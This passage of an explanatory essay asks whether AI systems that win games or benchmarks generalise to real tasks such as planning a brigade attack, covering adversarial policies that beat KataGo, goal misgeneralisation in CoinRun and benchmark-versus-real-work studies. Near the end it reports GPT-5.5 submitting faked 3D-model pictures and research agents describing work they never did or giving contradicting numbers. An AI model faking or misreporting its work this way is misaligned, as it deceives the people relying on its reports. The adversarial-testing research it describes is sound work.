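Other methods use unlabelled cases to predict a system's accuracy in a new setting. According to *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), these predictions are surprisingly good on average over many shifts, but they have no guarantee for any particular shift and are least reliable when the shift is large. An army planning its first real attack with the agent faces a single shift that is probably large.

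### No free lunch

Even a better learning algorithm would need assumptions. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and uses the previous mornings to predict whether each bowl will be tasty (T) or not (N). There are eight possible histories. The table compares a rule that predicts the same outcome as the day before with a rule that predicts the opposite. Both rules guess T on the first morning.

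| What happens | Mistakes expecting the same | Mistakes expecting the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each rule makes 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. It makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in each of three histories, two in each of another three, and is wrong every time in the remaining one. The same is true of all 128 possible rules, including those that ignore the past.

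Wolpert concluded from his no-free-lunch theorems that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, and some philosophers have read the theorems as a radical version of Hume's scepticism. But the average gives every possible history the same weight, which amounts to assuming that a fair coin toss decides each outcome. Past outcomes are useless for prediction in such a world, so every algorithm does equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify this assumption and has not done so.

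They accept a weaker conclusion, which does not depend on the average. Any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others. The brigade agent may still succeed in a real attack, but nobody can prove that it will without assuming something about real attacks.

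Many standard algorithms take such an assumption as an input. In empirical risk minimisation, the user supplies a set of candidate rules, and the algorithm picks the one with the fewest mistakes on the training examples. With M candidates and n examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln M / 2n)

For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about two percentage points. An algorithm that picked the candidate with the *most* mistakes would get close to the worst candidate just as reliably. Relative to the chosen set, picking the candidate with the fewest mistakes is therefore justified over picking the one with the most, regardless of what the no-free-lunch theorems imply about averages over all possible worlds.

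This is a good defence of learning algorithms, but it doesn't help the army much. Someone still has to justify the set of candidates, and if all the candidates plan real attacks badly, the algorithm will pick a bad one. The guarantee also requires that the examples be drawn independently from the distribution in which people will use the result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it holds under somewhat weaker conditions, but not much weaker ones. They add that in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, it is hard to separate the algorithm from the set of candidates at all.

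### The case for universal induction

This defence is weaker for general-purpose models, because people give them tasks for which nobody chose a suitable set of candidates. Past success does not solve this problem, because a bias that suited earlier tasks need not suit the next one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show this by the same kind of counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They conclude that a theory of general learning needs a universal bias, and argue for a version of a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

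Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture of the forecasts of all possible computer programs, with more weight on shorter programs. It can be compared with any rival by log loss, which penalises a forecaster for giving a low probability to what happens. The loss is one bit if the forecaster gave the outcome a probability of one half, two bits if it gave one quarter, and so on. If a rival has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives any series of events at least w times the probability that the rival gives it, so its total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits greater than the rival's. For a rival with a weight of one in a million, the difference is at most 20 bits, however many predictions they both make.

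Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggested that Solomonoff had arguably solved the problem of formalising the best possible inductive inference. One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so almost anything can count as simple. The 2026 paper answers this by giving the predictor access to everything its user already knows, including existing programs and data (the "information vantage point"). A program is then short if it is easy to construct from that knowledge. A rival predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about coming events that the vantage point lacks, and no short program can reliably create such information.

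If this is right, it counts against relying on simulation alone. The agent can work out more consequences of the simulator's rules by playing another million battles against itself, but it gets no new information about how well real trenches protect soldiers.

No computer can run the full method behind the guarantee, although Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate it. The guarantee also covers only log loss, under which a forecaster can hedge by giving probabilities, whereas a commander must choose whether to attack or wait. If a predictor must answer yes or no each time, Putnam's method can build a series that makes it wrong every time. Most importantly, the guarantee is relative. It means that no realistic alternative would predict much better, but predictions in an unfamiliar world may still be inaccurate, and an army might reasonably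 decide that the best available forecast is too poor to act on.

### Equal on the test, different in use

Every trained system has some inductive bias, but its developers often do not know what it is. Training a neural network can be like solving x + y = 10, which has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer 3 and 7 over 5 and 5. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many different systems that do equally well on test cases from the training distribution. The process then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

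Underspecification differs from the surgical ink problem, where relying on the marks improved the network's score. Any network that did as well as possible on the training distribution would have used the ink, so two networks trained in the same way should fail in the same way. With underspecification, a system that would work well in use may be among those with the best scores, but developers can't identify it from its score.

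To find out how common this is, D'Amour and colleagues trained systems to recognise images, analyse medical scans, process language and predict outcomes from patients' records. The systems for each task differed only in arbitrary details, such as the random seed (the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices), and had nearly the same scores on the ordinary test. The researchers then ran stress tests, which check particular behaviours that matter in use. Some compared results across groups of people, some changed the data in a specific way, and some altered single inputs to see whether the output changed when it should not. In every application, systems with nearly equal ordinary scores got different results on the stress tests, whereas a shift that was simply harder for all of them would have lowered their scores together.

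Suppose the army trains ten brigade agents from different random seeds, and each wins about 95 of 100 simulated battles. Six might have learned to anticipate the enemy's reserves, and four to exploit how deadly artillery is in the simulator. The interval of 89 to 98 percent would be correct for all ten, so it would not help the army identify the four to reject. A stress test with less deadly artillery might separate them, but the army would think to run it only if someone already suspected the artillery.

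Underspecification also weakens the inference from a trained system's success to the reliability of its training method. Even if one of the six good agents planned real attacks well, the army might retrain it from a new seed after a software update and get an agent of the other sort with the same 95 wins, so the new agent would need its own stress tests.

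## How did game-winning systems fare when conditions changed?

Learning theory does not predict how often a system with an excellent record will fail once conditions change. Games provide some evidence, because researchers can change the opponent, the level layout or the whole game and then count the wins.

### Famous victories and their conditions

| System | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (IBM, 1997) | Beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ | Six games, with engineers free to adjust the program between them |
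| AlphaGo (DeepMind, 2016) | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 | Five games on the standard board |
| AlphaZero (DeepMind, 2017) | Beat leading programs at chess, shogi and Go | A separate network for each game |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind, 2018–2019) | Beat two professionals 10–0 at the video game StarCraft II | One map, one of the game's three armies, and no need to move a camera |
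| OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2019) | Beat the world champion team 2–0 at the video game Dota 2 | 17 of more than 100 characters, with some features of the game switched off |

Deep Blue's win at chess was a poor guide to what its method could do elsewhere. The program searched about 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules its programmers had worked out with grandmasters. The same approach made little headway in Go, which has far more possible moves and where nobody could write good rules for judging a position. AlphaGo, which used neural networks, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 19 years after Deep Blue's win.

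AlphaStar lost when DeepMind took away one of its advantages. In the first ten games, it could take in everything visible on the map at once, while the professionals had to move a camera. A version that also had to move the camera lost a live game to one of the players AlphaStar had beaten 5–0, though this was a single game and the new version had trained for only about a week. DeepMind later trained agents under camera and speed limits closer to human ones, and they ranked above 99.8 percent of active players, so the method coped with stricter conditions after more training. When the publisher of Dota 2 updated the game, OpenAI's engineers likewise continued training their network on the new version.

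StarCraft and Dota are closer to war than chess is, since players cannot see everything and must act in real time. But *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that players of these games make most decisions quickly and instinctively. Winning at them is therefore weaker evidence that a system is good at slow deliberation.

AlphaZero is the strongest example of a game-winning method that carried over to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that it beat a world-champion program at each of chess, shogi and Go, without the handcrafted knowledge that traditional programs relied on. DeepMind used the same algorithm with almost the same settings for all three, but trained a separate network from scratch for each game.

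### A superhuman Go program meets a new kind of opponent

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) changed only KataGo's opponent, training programs solely to beat it.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they could not see the strengths of its connections. Their program, called the adversary, started with random moves and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

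The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo with its search switched off would pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9 percent of these games. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

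They repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and got a different attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The table gives search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move.

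| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. (The last two rows come from games without the passing rule, which made little difference.)

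The adversary was bad at Go and lost to amateurs, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Such results do not fit on a single scale of ability, so KataGo's wins over professionals did not imply that it would also beat weaker players.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat virtually anyone. He then beat Leela Zero, another strong program. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero. Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it to a new opponent, which the adversary mostly could not do.

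Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Years of ordinary play had given almost no evidence of how the program would do against someone looking for its flaws. The brigade agent's 95 wins have the same limitation if the defending officers fought each battle normally and never looked for the agent's weaknesses.

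### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a later version trained this way. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against that version, and the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games with KataGo using 4,096 search visits per move. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

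Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developers' own, which by then included many more attack positions. A new adversary won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another adversary beat a slightly older version without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

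For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used for the defence, won 81 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits. Humans find the various rings similar and equally easy to handle. KataGo had apparently learned to deal with particular rings without learning what they had in common.

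Lastly, the team replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. Ring attacks beat that program too. Because the weakness appears in separately trained programs and in two kinds of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and chooses moves the same way may never need to explore odd positions.

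If they are right, the KataGo experiments are evidence against the method as well as the trained system. An army that found such a weakness in its brigade agent could not expect to remove it by retraining from another random seed. Some evidence suggests that the problem goes beyond Go. In Nim, a children's matchstick game, the best strategy is known exactly, so researchers can check every move a program makes. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes a study that found that learning patterns was not enough to master even this game, and that more abstract representations might help.

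However, the attacks took a lot of computing. The ring adversary used about 14 percent as much as KataGo's training had, and retrained versions of KataGo took even more to beat. The researchers also needed unlimited access to KataGo's network, and an enemy would need a copy of the brigade agent to have the same access. Pelrine didn't need such access himself, but he learned the attack from a program that had it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

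### The right skills and the wrong goal

KataGo failed by playing badly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines another kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts capably when conditions change but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward from the intended one.

The researchers' main example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on many different ones and cannot succeed by memorising them. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

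"Gets the coin" and "goes to the end" had described every success in training equally well. This is a version of Goodman's riddle that an experiment can settle by moving the coin away from the end. The training levels varied enough for the agent to become good at jumping and dodging, but the coin's position never varied, which would have taught the agent what its goal was.

The same thing happened in other games:

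- An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, keys were scarce. When they were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

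The results were consistent across random seeds, so they reflect the training method and its levels rather than a single unlucky network. A little variety in training can sometimes fix the problem. When just 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level. The maze agent was harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large part of the maze.

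These remedies require someone to suspect beforehand that the coin's position matters. *CoinRun* (2023) presents a method that doesn't require this. Its agent keeps learning in the changed levels, without any reward there, and goes on to pursue the coin correctly. But the agent needs time in the new conditions, and an army's system would have to do that learning on the battlefield.

The brigade agent could have the same fault. Suppose that in every simulated battle, the objective was also the place the enemy defended most heavily. An agent that had learned to take the objective and one that had learned to attack the strongest position would have identical records. If a real commander wanted to take a lightly held bridge, the second agent might skillfully attack a more heavily defended position instead.

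### The same method in harder games

Researchers have since extended self-play to games that AlphaZero could not handle. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned from experience to predict the consequences of its moves, so it did not need the rules to plan. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go and did very well at 57 Atari video games. Like AlphaZero, it used a separate network for each game.

Stratego was harder. It is a board wargame in which each player has 40 pieces and cannot see the ranks of the opponent's pieces until they meet in battle. DeepMind (2022) acknowledged that methods like AlphaZero's "are not easily transferred to Stratego". According to Lopatka, in *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, won 84 percent of its games against human experts. It did not reach the level of the very best players.

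A program called Ataraxos has now passed that level. In a 20-game series against a four-time world champion, it won 15 games, drew four and lost one (AtaraxosAI, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*). Reaching this level cost a few thousand dollars, according to *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos played 163 million practice games, about 34 times fewer than DeepNash.

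Two changes to the method made this possible. In games with hidden information, self-play tends to cycle, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. The team countered this by letting the program change its strategy a lot early in training and only a little later. They also trained a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from how those pieces had moved. Before each move, Ataraxos samples several plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its options in each, and picks the move that turns out best.

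The method also works in other games. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the method beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a Stratego variant, beat the best programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu, and learned the cooperative card game Hanabi. These are successes of the method rather than of a single network, since a network built for a Stratego board cannot process a hand of cards.

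It is unclear whether Ataraxos has weaknesses like KataGo's. It played a fixed strategy, and Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses throughout the series. He won only one game, which is evidence that Ataraxos is robust. But he had only 20 games, whereas KataGo's weaknesses went unnoticed through years of human play until researchers trained a program to find them. A similar attack on Ataraxos would be a much harder test.

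Ordinary self-play is sometimes enough to beat the best human players. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players plan far ahead and cannot see everything their opponent does. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent this way for seven days on four graphics processors. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The second player still won 36 percent of the games, so "superhuman" here means better than anyone else over many games.

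Together, these results support the claim that researchers can now often use the method to produce a superhuman player of a new game with modest resources. But the researchers did much of the generalising themselves, by working out what hidden information required and redesigning the program accordingly. They could also simulate each game exactly and very fast. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs more than 40 million frames a second on one processor. Nobody has an exact simulator of a brigade attack, so success in a seventh or eighth game would add little to the case for using the method there.

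### One agent in games it has not seen

Every success so far came from a system trained on the game it won. More recent agents have some ability in games they weren't trained on, so their results are direct evidence about how well a trained system's skills transfer.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a DeepMind agent, built on a large language model, that follows instructions in three-dimensional video games. The researchers tested it in two games excluded from its training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. Its predecessor had struggled in both, but SIMA 2 completed some non-trivial tasks. The researchers also recruited people who had played other video games but never these, and gave them written instructions. They concluded that the agent was approaching the level of these newcomers.

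This is real transfer, which AlphaZero's networks lacked, but at a much lower level of skill. The superhuman systems have all practised the very game at which they excel. One system can cope with an unfamiliar game, but it plays about as well as a beginner. An advocate who expects superhuman performance in an unfamiliar task therefore can't cite any of these systems as an example.

It is also hard to be sure that a game is unfamiliar. People have written so much about Minecraft online that an agent built on a language model may know a lot about it without having played. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test for algorithms that play many games. The test uses 19 established games kept out of development, and adds new games generated from written rules because an algorithm tuned on well-known games might succeed only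 on those.

The newest agents are unreliable too. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that agents often move towards the objective without reaching it, even when the game pauses while they think. Their scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game, so a claim that an agent can handle new games has to specify the harness as well as the model.

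## Does success on some tasks predict success on others in general-purpose models?

AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, but a single large language model can write software, answer legal questions and play a game that is new to it. The language model's success at one task might therefore be evidence about its ability at the others. Some well-known critics of AI rejected this kind of inference long before such models existed.

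### The first-step fallacy

In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of repeatedly treating a limited success as the first step on a continuous path to general intelligence. He quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each taller tree brings the monkey closer, but climbing will never get it there. Dreyfus thought the obstacle for AI was common sense, the everyday understanding of things and people that nobody writes down.

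The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed the same assumption first among four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Erik Larson, also a computer scientist, went further in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), arguing that narrow successes bring general intelligence no closer because general intelligence depends on abduction, which nobody knows how to program. Hunter and Bowen base their argument about AI generals on the same claim.

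Later progress has refuted the forecast, usually made alongside these arguments, that systems which learn from data would stay narrow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a single underlying model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. Larson's claim is now very hard to maintain, because developers built these models by scaling up text prediction and adding reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced the game-playing programs.

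The criticism of the inference still holds, however. Someone who took Deep Blue's victory in 1997 as a first step towards general AI would have been right that such systems were coming, but for a bad reason, because nobody built them by improving a chess program. Progress at one task is evidence of progress towards another only if something connects the two. Researchers have looked for that connection in general-purpose models by comparing many models' scores on different tasks and by training a model on one task to see what else improves.

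### A common factor in benchmark scores

A model that beats another at mathematics will probably beat it at programming too. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman explained it by a general factor of intelligence. The 2023 paper *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* was an early attempt to apply their technique, factor analysis, to language models. Before then, there were too few capable models to compare.

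A simple relative of factor analysis, called principal component analysis, works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that all have the same average and spread.
2. Calculate the correlation r between each pair of columns. It is 1 if the two scores rise in perfect step and 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together.
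3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. The share of the variation it explains is its variance divided by the total variance of all the columns, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

If k benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with each other, that share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.875, it is 90 percent. If the five were unrelated, it would be only 20 percent.

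*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a general factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Larger samples have given lower figures. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found about 66 percent for 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The studies used different methods, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

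*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, rather than a single dominant factor. Comprehension explained the most, at 33 percent of the shared variation, and its correlation with reasoning was only 0.51. The study with the 90 percent figure gives 0.42 as the lowest correlation between any two benchmarks, but elsewhere reports 0.04 between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge. If the second figure is right, a model's score on one of those tests barely predicts its score on the other.

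A strong common factor does not show that one ability causes all the scores. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose that models have 100 unrelated skills, and that each benchmark draws equally on 80 of them, chosen at random. Any two benchmarks share about 64 skills, so their correlation is about 64/80, or 0.8. With five such benchmarks, the first principal component explains 84 percent of the variation, even though the skills are unrelated.

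Differences in funding could produce the same pattern. Brigades in rich armies have better guns, radios and field hospitals than brigades in poor ones, so scores for gunnery, signalling and surgery would correlate across brigades even though gunnery practice doesn't improve surgery. Similarly, developers with larger budgets can train larger models on more data of every kind. Ilić and Gignac found that general-factor scores rose with a model's number of parameters (its adjustable connection strengths), though with diminishing returns. Correlations alone cannot show whether the factor indicates intelligence or achievement, which is the question they raise in their subtitle.

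Forecasters can sometimes use the correlation between benchmarks without knowing its cause. The average correlation in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is 0.82, so the score on one benchmark typically accounts for about two thirds (0.82²) of the variation in another. This is a decent basis for guessing how a new model will do on a similar benchmark. But it doesn't cover tasks that such studies leave out, such as planning a brigade attack, and the tested tasks may be very alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the high agreement as partly a flaw of current testing, because many benchmarks measure the same thing.

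The correlation also shrinks when all the models being compared are good. Suppose models' general level has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points, and each benchmark adds unrelated differences with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 10²/(10² + 4²), or 0.86. Among the few best models, the general level might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, which would lower the correlation to 3²/(3² + 4²), or 0.36.

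Real models show this kind of unevenness. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167, so the overall ranking was a poor guide for someone choosing between the two for programming.

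### Does training on one task improve others?

Researchers can test for a causal link between tasks more directly by training a model on one task and measuring its performance on others before and after the training.

Mathematics is a popular task for such training because answers are easy to check. Huan and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), examined more than 20 models that had become good at it. They compared the gains in mathematics with the gains in other reasoning tasks, such as programming and planning, and in tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. The gains carried over to other tasks in only some of the models.

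The effect of mathematics training on other tasks depended largely on the training method. Huan and colleagues trained one model on mathematics alone in different ways. Reinforcement learning generally improved the model on other tasks as well, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them. Anyone who wants to infer wider ability from a higher mathematics score therefore needs to know how the developers trained the model.

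Training on simple games can improve a model's performance at other tasks. *Play to Generalize* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model that handles both pictures and text. The model practised Snake, an arcade game in which the player steers a growing snake towards food, and Rotation, a spatial puzzle that the researchers designed. It then did better at Atari games it had not practised and at questions in mathematics and other academic subjects. Training on both games helped more than training on either alone.

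This is good evidence that practice at a game can improve other abilities, but it is far from showing that a strong player is generally competent. The model was small, at seven billion parameters, and a larger one that already answers such questions well may gain less. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers worded the prompts and designed the rewards, so play alone did not produce them. Both kinds of task were also well defined, since the games had known rules and the academic questions had known answers.

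*Stratagem* (2026) tries to separate transferable game reasoning from the rest by having an evaluator judge whether a model's reasoning during a game would apply in fields such as mathematics and programming. Listing every case, computing the expected payoff of each and choosing the best would count as transferable, but betting because a king usually wins would not, since that is true only in one card game. Both approaches could win the same hand of poker. The brigade agent may have relied on overpowered artillery, which would resemble betting on the king, and inspecting its reasoning might reveal this.

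Few studies have measured how well such gains carry over to real-world tasks. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly inferred this from performance inside a game or from total scores on outside benchmarks. It groups generated game tasks with real-world visual problems that require the same kind of reasoning, so researchers can test each ability separately. For example, a model might carry over its skill at judging distances but not at planning routes, and a total score would hide that difference.

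### Benchmark scores and paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can do a freelancer's job from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

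| Date | Best system | Share of projects done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

This is extremely fast progress on work that resembles paid work. Some of the rise up to July came from changes to the models' tools and budgets. The July agents worked in a loop in which a second agent inspected the files as a demanding client would and sent them back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while its rivals had $50. It attempted only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, but it would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed all the rest. The index therefore measures a model together with its tools and budget, and a user with a cheaper set-up should expect worse results.

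High benchmark scores did not guarantee a high score on freelance projects. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but in Anthropic's November results it scored about 21 percent on freelance projects, half of Fable 5.2's score.

Project length does not reliably predict difficulty for AI either. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold across the index's varied projects. An agent's success at ten-hour programming jobs is therefore weak evidence that it can complete a ten-hour animation job.

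The organisers also tried replacing the human judges with AI. The automated judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but put GPT-5.5's success rate almost three times too high. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, the ranking was more reliable than the scores. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model itself.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do such work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Real tasks also require finding the relevant context first. In October the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each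 averaged 65 percent.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the next pair of models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on Epoch's work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

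A different set of tasks gives a different winner. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite being weak at software engineering. Both results may be right. Epoch's tasks best predict how well a model will perform at an organisation that works like Epoch, while the GDPx tasks are a better guide for one that designs chips or trades shares.

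Performance varies just as much inside one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Predicting the second rate from the first would overestimate it by a factor of about three.

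On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate doubled from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. With the same agents, a team that delegated nine monitoring tasks for every serving task would see a success rate of about 74 percent, while a team that did the reverse would see about 30 percent.

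### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

These results could simply reflect that each model is better at some kinds of work than others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a more systematic pattern, a "growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". A task is verifiable if someone can easily check whether the result is right. If they are correct, even many successes on verifiable tasks are weak evidence about performance on open-ended ones.

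*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) takes its main evidence from what it calls shadow evaluations. An agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, does its own research and writes its own paper. The original authors then grade the result, since they know the question better than an overworked reviewer would. The two questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network.

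The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers. According to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when its method failed, reviewed its own work too leniently, and left much of its time and computing unused.

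Two case studies are a small sample, and some experts thought that better software around the model would have solved part of the problem. The model was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored only 8.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index in July, about a fifth of the best result in November. But larger and later tests have had similar results. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, and asked scientists at US national laboratories what an acceptable follow-up must contain. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

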